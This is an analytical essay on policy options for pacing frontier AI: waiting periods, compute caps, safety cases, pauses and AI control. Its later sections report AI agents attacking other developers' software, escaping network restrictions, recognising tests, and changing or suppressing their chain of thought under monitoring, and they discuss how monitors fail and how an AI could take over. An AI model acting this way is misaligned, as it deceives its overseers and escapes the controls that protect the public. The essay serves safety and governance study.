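A company can also postpone one large pretraining run, as Anthropic did by at least six weeks in late 2026. Everything else may continue, including smaller experiments and reinforcement learning on existing models. Auditors would have to check that none of the company's data centres had started the run.

The research that the company is still allowed to do makes up for some of the time lost to this brake. Amodei expects this to happen during Anthropic's delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Lifland calls the improvements that build up in the meantime a software overhang. They could cause a sudden jump in capability when the run starts, and another country could steal them before then.

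### A safeguard-gated threshold

A safeguard-gated threshold bars a company from training or using a model above a set capability level until the company has shown that its safeguards are adequate. The company usually has to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their objections.

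Unlike the other brakes, this one gives companies a reason to invest in control measures.

*How to pace the US frontier* describes a numerical risk limit. Several independent assessors would estimate the risk that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that risk below, for example, 1% a month. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk is about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The AI Futures Project calls the 1% limit enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose 1% because it thinks the United States could not do much better alone, and it estimates the risk at 75% if companies develop AI at full speed.

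The obvious way to get around a safeguard test is to persuade the assessors that a risky model is safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate one for its real decisions.

### How much time each brake gains

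Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what Amodei's measures would achieve, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. The model includes recursive self-improvement. The speed of research depends on computing power for experiments and on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth doing. In the model, computing power grows along a fixed path, however fast AI improves. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Lifland gives the median of a wide range of results.

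A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day period would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. The 60-to-90-day estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that the company follows the rule the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

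The second milestone slips further than the first because the delays accumulate. Suppose the first model takes 60 days to do the research for the second, each later model requires the same amount of research, and each model works twice as fast as the one before. Suppose also that the company must wait 60 days before using each new model, and always uses the newest one available.

| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a 60-day wait | Delay |
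|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Day 60 | Day 60 | 0 days |
| Third | Day 90 | Day 120 | 30 days |
| Fourth | Day 105 | Day 150 | 45 days |
| Fifth | Day 112.5 | Day 180 | 67.5 days |
| Sixth | About day 116 | Day 195 | About 79 days |

The company has to develop the third model with the help of the first, because the second is still in its waiting period. The delay grows with each later model, and by the fifth it is longer than the waiting period.

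Postponing a single pretraining run has much less effect. Lifland's model suggests a six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. While the run waits, research continues with existing AI models, and the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, the company does 42 days' worth of research in the six weeks instead of 46.2. Once it has the new model, it can make up the missing 4.2 days' worth in just under four days. The late run can also use any better algorithms researchers have found in the meantime.

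A 14-day wait therefore gains more than a six-week delay, provided that a company applies it to successive models rather than dropping it after one.

A cap on research compute gains the most time in the AI Futures Project's estimates. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, when AI-driven research makes progress extremely fast. They think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to prepare a more lasting policy.

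### How far to trust the estimates

The length of these delays depends on disputed assumptions about how fast AI will speed up research. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed the model mainly by splitting research taste into two skills: picking small experiments whose gains carry over to large training runs, and choosing goals that matter in real use, where success is harder to measure. He assumed that AI would improve at the second skill only a sixth as fast as at the first. He forecasts AI that outperforms top experts at practically everything in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both skills improve at the faster rate.

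A waiting period would probably gain less if AI accelerates research more slowly. The AI Futures Project expects it to have larger effects when the acceleration is fast. The waiting period is therefore a precaution with fairly little downside if the fears of rapid self-improvement turn out to be wrong.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do on real work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario suggests. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence against this view, but it covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than messy ones.

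The case for a research compute cap depends on the assumption that research needs a lot of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would instead double every fourteen. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out AI improving explosively through better software alone.

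*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled each year, which suggests that a cap will matter more over time. Still, the analysis gives little reason to think that compute caps alone would dramatically slow such innovation. Its estimates cover one improvement at a time, though, and a company-wide cap also limits how many ideas a company can test at once, including those that fail.

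The ranking of the brakes is therefore more reliable than the specific delays in days or months. A rule that slows research keeps adding to the delay, while a single late training run doesn't affect most of the research. The cap's ranking above the waiting period is less certain because it depends on how strict each rule is.

### Whether to cap compute or test safeguards

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want waiting periods but disagree about what the main brake should be. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland agrees that the government should have that power, but the AI Futures Project would rather start with a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the safeguards.

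*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes the project's case against pacing AI development with safety cases. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval. Regulators could also favour one company over another in ways that would be hard to prove, whereas a compute cap applies the same limit to every company.

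Westover's other main objection would hold even if auditors could always tell whether a model was safe to use. A company would plan to stop only when it was close to danger, and stopping might take longer than it expected. Thieves could also steal the algorithms for a dangerous model that the company had decided not to use. And competitors would find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a costly slowdown now.

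The AI Futures Project itself argued for safeguard tests in its August proposal, calling a well-run version ideal. A fixed cap gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research. A cap also works poorly against a specific problem. If a company catches a model trying to give its successor the same bad aims, it should take that model out of use, which slowing all research by the same amount would not do. The group also warned that tests might fail if assessors were incompetent or gave in to pressure, so its two posts differ more about the right order than about the final goal.

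In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run. If one were much easier to pass politically, they would push for that one.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, would make any slowdown conditional on risk thresholds. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. IFP stresses that faster AI progress could bring new cures and economic growth, and its proposal might still allow progress much faster than today's. A conditional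 slowdown avoids imposing a cap that turns out to be unnecessary, but someone still has to judge when the danger has become serious.

Compute caps also need judgement, since auditors have to decide which jobs count as capability work. A mistake in that decision lets research go somewhat faster than intended, whereas a mistake about a safety case could put an uncontrollable model into use. That is a good reason to begin with a cap or a long waiting period while the science of risk assessment is immature. But neither can show that a model is safe to use. A company that spends only 15% of its compute on research will still reach dangerous capabilities eventually, and will then need a working safeguard test.

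The delays in the table are the AI Futures Project's estimates.

| Instrument | What it forbids | What a company may still do | Step it slows | Main way round | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on one training run | Runs above a set number of operations | Smaller runs and all research | Large training runs | Distillation and better algorithms | No estimate |
| Research compute cap | Spending more than a set share of compute on capability work | Serve customers, do safety research | Experiments and training | Hidden chips, mislabelled work | About a year to the intelligence explosion, with a 15% cap |
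| Waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones for a set time | Test and sell the new model, do research with older ones | The step from one model to the next | Small upgrades, research through outside users | 60–90 days: about 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to automated white-collar work. 14 days: about 2 and 4 weeks |
| Delayed pretraining run | Starting one large run before a set date | All other research and training | One training run | Continued research | 2–3 days for a six-week delay, probably slightly too low |
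| Safeguard-gated threshold | Training or using a model above a set level without adequate safeguards | Anything below the level, and more once safeguards are adequate | Training, internal use or release | Misleading or pressuring the assessors | Depends on the assessors' decisions |

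## Deciding when to hold, for how long and at what cost

A month of delay can be worth much more at one level of capability than at another. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, calls the most valuable stretch the "critical window", the range of capability shortly before models become dangerous, when preparation achieves most. Researchers can then test control measures on models much like the ones they worry about, and build "model organisms", which are models they train to have a dangerous trait in order to study it.

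Stronger models can also do more of the safety research. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers working for a similar time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. This is only one project, but it suggests that a month of safety work achieves more with today's models than it did in 2023.

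Holding just below the danger level leaves less room for error than holding earlier, because testers may recognise a dangerous ability only after a model has it. A long hold there also gives thieves more time to steal a nearly dangerous model. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time at lower capability levels may be better while security is weak, because rivals then have less to steal or copy.

### A lead that a company can spend only once

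A company or country that holds while its rivals continue uses up its lead, so it has to choose when to hold. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten described a "surgical pause", which would start just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less than the lead. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would hold for just under two years. Such a pause is hard to time because people may not know how close AI is to becoming dangerous or how long the lead is.

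Alexander (2026) still defends a version of this in *Against SURA*, as a backup in case a global pause proves impossible. The companies that take alignment seriously would stop together and use their joint lead to do research with models on the brink of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues.

An AI company's lead over its rivals may be very short. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes a show of hands at a talk by Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were about three months and a third of it, which amounts to about one month for safety. A show of hands is a crude survey, but about 40% of the hundred or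 so people present worked at frontier AI companies.

Suppose a month of safety work in the critical window is worth three months of it today. A company with a three-month lead would then gain the equivalent of nine months of today's work by holding late, but only three by holding now. If rivals agreed to hold together for a year now, they would gain twelve. The case for holding early is therefore strongest when it brings an agreement to hold for longer, or when nobody can be trusted to stop at the right moment later.

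### How an overhang builds up

If a rule stops only the largest training runs, chipmakers keep improving their chips and companies keep building data centres, so the same budget buys a larger run each month. Researchers also keep finding better methods, so each run needs less compute for the same result. Both changes make the next run more profitable, which attracts more money. When the rule ends, companies use the new chips, data centres, methods and money all at once.

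In an invented example, a company's largest training run before a one-year pause uses 100 units of compute. During the year, its chip capacity doubles and its methods become three times as efficient. Its first run after the pause uses 200 units and achieves what 600 would have achieved with the old methods. Without the pause, the company would have reached the equivalent of about 245 units after six months and 600 after twelve. The pause has only removed the models in between, which would have given developers a chance to find faults while the stakes were lower, without delaying the strongest model.

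One remedy is to restrict research as well as training. A pause on large runs alone leaves most of the research untouched, because final training runs use only about 10% of a company's research and development compute, according to the one estimate that *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* relies on. If a research compute cap held the gain from better methods to 20%, the first run after the pause would be equivalent to 240 units instead of 600.

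Regulators could also lift the limit in steps, for example by doubling it every three months from the equivalent of 100 units and testing each new generation. Because methods have improved, a run of 67 units in the first version of the example already matches 200 of the old ones, so the first new ceiling on raw compute would have to be lower than the one before the pause.

A company that pauses might not catch up all the way afterward. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple cases, in which the company either jumps back to where it would have been or resumes at its old rate from where it stopped. The real outcome is probably somewhere in between. A company that jumps all the way back loses little of its lead, while one that resumes at its old rate makes no sudden jump but lets its rivals gain the full length of the pause. Critics of pauses often raise both the overhang and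 the lost lead. Each concern can be partly right, but the larger one is, the smaller the other should be.

There are two reasons to expect an incomplete jump. First, researchers can test some methods only in very large runs. Reasoning training, for instance, would hardly have worked on a model as small as GPT-2. Second, demand for chips might fall in a slowdown of several years, which would slow chipmakers' progress because they learn by producing at scale. The June essay treats this fall in demand as uncertain, since the industry is short of compute and might buy every available chip anyway.

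Some people would go further and restrict the supply of chips or the publication of research. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter guessed that heavy restrictions on chip supply could often gain 15 to 30 years on their own. Another wanted to limit what researchers may publish, because they feared someone would find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on publishing would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

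### Whether a pause adds time where it matters

The June essay's main argument is that an early pause delays capability growth without slowing it once it resumes. For example, if capability rises by one point a month and the critical window runs from 10 to 14 points, a pause before 10 points makes the window start later, but it still lasts four months.

| Course taken | Months in the critical window |
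|---|---|
| No limit | 4 |
| Six-month pause before the window, then the old rate | 4 |
| Six-month pause before the window, then double the old rate because of an overhang | 2 |
| Half the old rate throughout the window | 8 |
| Six-month pause inside the window, then the old rate | 10 |

An early pause adds no time in the window, and can shorten that time if it creates an overhang. The loss is smaller if the pause ends long before the window opens, because the overhang then has time to run out.

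The last row shows that this argument is more about timing than about pauses. The essay treats a pause as a stronger form of slowing down. It suggests that the best policy may be to slow down on the way into the window, stop there for a while, and then let capability grow slowly again. A full pause may be right if danger arrives suddenly, there are no good warning signs, preparation takes too long for a slowdown to be enough, or researchers learn nearly as much from weaker models.

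In this argument, work done before the critical window opens also counts for almost nothing. That was reasonable for the weak models of 2023. But if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models, the window may already be open, and a pause today would not be early in the essay's sense.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends restrictions that officials can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. Each company would face a yearly cap on research compute. Below the cap, it would pay a tax that rises steeply with use, and a separate limit on single training runs would stop it from putting its whole allowance into one model. A company could get a higher cap with an approved safety case for faster progress. As compute becomes more valuable, companies will pay the tax and do more research, which releases some of the overhang but also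 makes the restrictions less effective at slowing progress.

Officials may be too slow to adjust such a system by hand, so the essay suggests limits that tighten automatically when a measure passes a set threshold. The measure could be the share of compute that goes to internal research or the growth rate of a capability index. Another option is a schedule that officials fix in advance and can override. The essay also reports a concern that a government that prepares such a system early may use it when another tool would work better.

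### Amodei's case for a slowdown without a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he still wants the extra year or two of alignment work he asked for in September.

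The best argument for his position starts from his view that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Careful training, tests of the model's internals, and a willingness to hold back a model that seems suspicious could make the risk very small. Slower progress gives developers time for this work while still supplying them with better models to study, and it gives the public time to debate how to use the technology. If democratic countries coordinate, no company has to lose its place to a less careful rival, and the United States can keep its lead over China.

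His proposals may not provide the time he asks for. Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would gain only a few months. Gaining the rest would require longer waiting periods or a government that blocks unsafe models.

Critics also question Amodei's confidence that careful work will be enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes him for asserting this without argument. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, which would still be far too fast, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

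The comparison is fair only if developers get no warning before they reach the edge. They have had some warning from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which did limited damage and left records that investigators could study. But a warning from one kind of failure may not help with another. Developers would get very little warning from a model that hid its aims until it was strong enough to act on them.

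### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. According to Lifland, the pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal to slow down. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out the deal the group hopes for. Its recommended course, Plan A, delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario assumes that the American government makes wise choices, while other countries behave as the group thinks they really would. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal, though Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he personally expects it before 2030.

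ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the dates of the main stages.

| Period | Limit on capability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| From 2029 | No new models for a time | The United States and China make a deal; people keep using existing models |
| 2030–2035 | Up to the level of top human experts | Use of AI spreads in stages under international supervision |
| 2035–2039 | Held at that level | Researchers work on making stronger AI trustworthy |
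| From 2040 | Loosened if the safety work has succeeded | AI develops into superintelligence |

Plan A therefore includes both an early pause and a late hold. The early pause, which Semafor puts at a couple of years, gives governments time to set up the deal. The late hold gives researchers years to work with the strongest AI they can still contain. Between the two is a period of pacing, in which the United States and China raise a shared ceiling at the same rate.

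The late hold relies mainly on AI control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes keeping the models in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do and report suspicious behaviour to people. Security teams keep attacking the defences to find weaknesses. The planners do not think these measures would contain a superintelligence, so they keep the capability ceiling at the level of top human experts. Billions of copies of these models then work on alignment.

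The planners also see reasons not to hold for much longer. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. A country that hid a small share of its chips might secretly build superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would let more people build dangerous AI. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible during a hold, and capable AI might help prevent them. A hold therefore has to last long enough for the research but end before the agreement protecting it breaks down.

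Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may have put the scenario's steps in the wrong order. Almost nothing important happens in it until the deal with China, but he now thinks serious American rules should come first and would make a deal more likely. This fits the group's call for an immediate pause. Neither government seems willing. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected Amodei's much milder proposal in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing called it a Cold War playbook.

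### The case against slowing down

Delaying AI means more deaths if AI would otherwise have found cures sooner. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Fist and Khan say a delay could also mean losing out on abundant robotic labour.

Suppose that delaying AI by a year would also delay cures, and that 10 million people would die as a result, an invented figure. About 8 billion people are alive, so the delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. Anyone who puts that chance at 10% or more will probably think a year's delay is worth it. Someone who doubts the danger, or doubts that a year would reduce it, will see the delayed cures as the only thing at stake.

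A pause could also last much longer than planned. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that rapid progress depends on a huge flow of investment. If a pause frightened investors away, restarting would be difficult, and only the slow improvement of chips would continue. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk to human survival. The overhang objection assumes nearly the opposite about investment, that money and chips pile up during a pause and rush back in when it ends. Both outcomes are possible, but a short pause with a fixed end seems more likely to cause an overhang, and a long one with no clear end seems more likely to drive investors away.

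Trump cites the US lead over China as his reason for rejecting a slowdown, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. People who worry most about authoritarian control of AI have good reason to oppose a slowdown in one country alone. They have less reason to oppose a deal that slows both countries, if each can check that the other is complying.

Sceptics also say the danger is unproven. Fist and Khan take the risks of automated AI research seriously but concede that the evidence makes them hard to evaluate. They note that Epoch AI's public index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which is evidence on the other side. Fist and Khan want the government to prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved wrong. Otherwise, politicians might respond to a crisis with something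 crude, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would block useful applications along with risky research.

A slowdown at the frontier need not slow the whole economy. Semafor argues that existing models could drive years of growth if companies built enough data centres to use them widely. The AI Futures Project forecasts much faster growth. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in the project's Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. These forecasts come from a hopeful scenario and depend on AI reaching the level of top experts on schedule.

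The two sides often mean different things by "fast". According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most people who signed the July letter want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents want it to. They want to prevent a far greater acceleration, which many of their opponents do not expect. If that acceleration never comes, a limit aimed only at it would have few downsides.

### How much time the research needs

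Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how long it will take to make powerful AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the United States might be able to do the work while it is still ahead, and a pause would give up benefits for little gain. If the work takes many years, no lead is long enough, so an agreement with China becomes necessary and an early pause makes sense as a first step. Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

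Part of the gap comes from different goals. Amodei wants to reduce the risk greatly, while the AI Futures Project wants high confidence before anyone builds an AI that could end human control. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project supposes, for illustration, that a well-run American slowdown would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. That would be a great reduction, but a 40% risk is still terrible and far from high confidence. AI control has the nearer goal of containing the next model and may need much less time for each step.

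The evidence for a short timetable is that AI is already speeding up safety work, as Anthropic's project showed, and that several of OpenAI's failures in July had known remedies. Neither is strong evidence about superintelligence. The models did well on a problem where researchers could measure improvement, but nobody can yet measure whether a future superintelligence would be trustworthy. The same models speed up capabilities work, so safety research can move much faster and still fall behind.

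Developers could collect better evidence by building control measures with access only to an older model and then testing them on its successors. If the measures keep working over several generations with small repairs, an extra year or two could accomplish a lot. If they fail in a new way against each new model, the AI Futures Project's longer timetable becomes more plausible.

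## Using the time to strengthen control, and deciding when to lift the limit

People who build control measures normally have to adapt them to a stronger model every few months. While a limit holds, they can study one model long enough to find its faults, repair the defences around it and test the repairs. A company that stops training stronger models also has spare chips and researchers for this work. Some of the work doesn't need extra chips or researchers, though, and takes months however much the company spends.

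### Work on a model that stays the same

Securing the model's weights should come first, because a company that cannot prevent their theft cannot safely hold a powerful model for long. Christiano (2026), who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him explaining that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen.

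Calendar time is the main limit on security work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August. A significant number of other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to systems that met its new security standard. Extra chips do little to speed up such a move, because engineers have to check that each job still works under the new restrictions.

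Monitoring needs compute because another model has to read what each agent does. OpenAI began monitoring agents' full work records, including their chains of thought, for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026 (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A cap makes monitoring easier because chips that would have trained new models can run monitors, but human reviewers are harder to find. Anthropic's monitors blocked more than 21,000 of its roughly one billion agent decisions. If a person spent five minutes checking whether each block was a false alarm, the reviews would take almost 1,800 hours, or about a year's work.

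Progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network, depends on skilled people and access. Outsiders can test a model's answers through an ordinary connection, but they need the weights to study its insides. This work matters for control because the same act can have different causes. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, an Anthropic model that hacked another company wrongly thought it was in a simulation, while OpenAI's agents were fully aware of what they were doing when they attacked Hugging Face. Developers would fix those two faults differently, so they need to be able to tell them apart. A hold probably helps interpretability more than it helps most other work, because researchers may have to redo much of their analysis whenever the company trains a new network.

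Testing takes compute, and outside testers also need access to models that the company has not released. Rare failures take the most effort to rule out. If a model never misbehaves in n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on such tests is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, they need about 30,000 clean runs. If each task lasts a day, the runs take about 82 years in total, so testers have to spread them over many machines.

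Testers can also look for ways to correct a model's behaviour while the model stays unchanged. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulations to see whether Astra would go beyond its task and attack software that other developers rely on. It completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The behaviour became much less common when the testers told Astra that anything they had not listed was out of scope.

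Incident response depends on drills and on who has the authority to stop a run. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Instant detection would have saved only those 15 minutes. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told two members of Congress it is developing automated shutdown. Staff would still have to rehearse with it often enough to trust it, since a false alarm can interrupt a very expensive run.

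Staff practice may be the slowest to change, and a two-week pause will not undo habits that a company formed while racing. OpenAI had not used known control methods that would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, so AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* calls for investment in usable tools and organisational change as well as research.

AI can speed up the research needed to strengthen control much more than it can speed up putting the results into practice. Suppose a hardening programme takes twelve months, with eight months of coding and experiments and four of moving systems, training staff and running drills. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the programme still takes 4.8 months. A three-month hold would be too short even if the coding and experiments took no time at all, because the remaining work takes four months.

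### Why defences might carry over

A hold gains little in the long run if the defences developed during it fail against the next model. Network barriers, limits on access and a practised shutdown procedure should keep much of their value because they work whatever a model's aims are, although a model that is better at hacking will find more of their flaws. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can improve safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit AI safety research because he thinks current strategies will be enough, adds that progress has been smooth, so developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each mistake.

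Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who researches alignment, thinks AI models can do much of the monitoring of other models. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he argues that models are already too capable for people alone to supervise reliably. He thinks alignment has nonetheless kept improving, partly because models do not yet scheme or collude to a significant degree, so developers can use some models to monitor others.

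Barak developed this idea in a later post, which Mowshowitz summarises. Under his plan, people would use AI monitoring and control to stay in charge, and aligned AI systems would stay more capable than misaligned ones. With that lead, they would keep misaligned AI from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks developers are not on course for this. The plan would also need a limit on how fast AI improves, and he has found no good way to choose or enforce one.

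A small calculation shows why the rate matters. Suppose testers need T months to establish that a new model is trustworthy enough to monitor others, and capability grows by g units a month. The newest trusted monitor is then g × T units behind the newest model. If a monitor can reliably watch models up to G units ahead of it, control holds only while

g ≤ G / T

If checking a model takes six months and the trusted monitor can lag behind the newest model by at most 3 units of capability, capability can grow by at most 0.5 units a month. At 1 unit a month, the monitor would be 6 units behind, and testers would have to finish their checks in three months to keep the gap to 3. Holding capability steady for six months lets them catch up completely, because the held model can then become a trusted monitor, but the gap opens again once growth resumes.

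The calculation assumes that testers can tell a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only while someone is watching. Barak expects that if models began to scheme, researchers would find it hard even to measure their alignment, because models already understand a good deal about their situations. He also doubts that developers can leave the problem to AI. Models can help with alignment research, but the work takes repeated rounds of experiments, and meanwhile companies keep using AI in higher-stakes settings.

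Dependence on AI help also makes failure harder to reverse. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a race in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems as long as people can catch and correct uncooperative behaviour. If people fall too far behind, they lose the help they need to catch up, and the loss of control becomes stable. Slowing AI progress therefore helps most before people fall behind.

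Another objection is that a lead may not protect anyone if attack is much easier than defence. In the discussion of Barak's earlier essay, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a critic rejected the idea that good AI will keep bad AI in check and warned that an AI could threaten humanity with engineered bacteria. The defenders' AI might be cleverer and still fail to protect everybody. This is a reason to set the danger level well below the point where one misaligned system could make such a weapon.

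### Tests and readable reasoning are becoming less reliable

The two main ways to check whether a model is trustworthy are to test its behaviour and to read its chain of thought. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. An OpenAI researcher warns in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that developers are losing the ability to see how models act when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not, and the researcher thinks slower progress alone will not fix this.

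The economics blogger Nicholas Decker doubts that a hold devoted to alignment research would achieve much. He compares AI to aviation, where engineers find problems in real aircraft and fix them one at a time. He does not expect them to learn how to make flying saucers safe before anyone builds one. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* responds with a thought experiment in which demons enslave Decker and beat him for mistakes and escape attempts, so he learns to avoid both. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. They can infer very little from his good record about what the copies will do once they can win a revolt.

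The story is a good argument against the idea that patching faults will be enough, but it also counts against relying on a hold. Researchers who study a model for years may learn only how it behaves while it is too weak to succeed at anything worse. To learn more, they need methods that do not depend on its good behaviour in a test.

Reading the chain of thought used to look like one of those methods. OpenAI told its models to change how they wrote their reasoning and measured how often they succeeded. Financial Express reports that for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when testers told it that it was being monitored. A monitor designed around GPT-5.5's inability to control its reasoning would have relied on an assumption that no longer held two models later.

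These results have limits. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, they come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. Astra was also less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and it set off about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But these good numbers are hard to interpret because Astra can recognise tests.

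The trend continued in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reports from OpenAI's safety document that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Astra's weaker work on safety research

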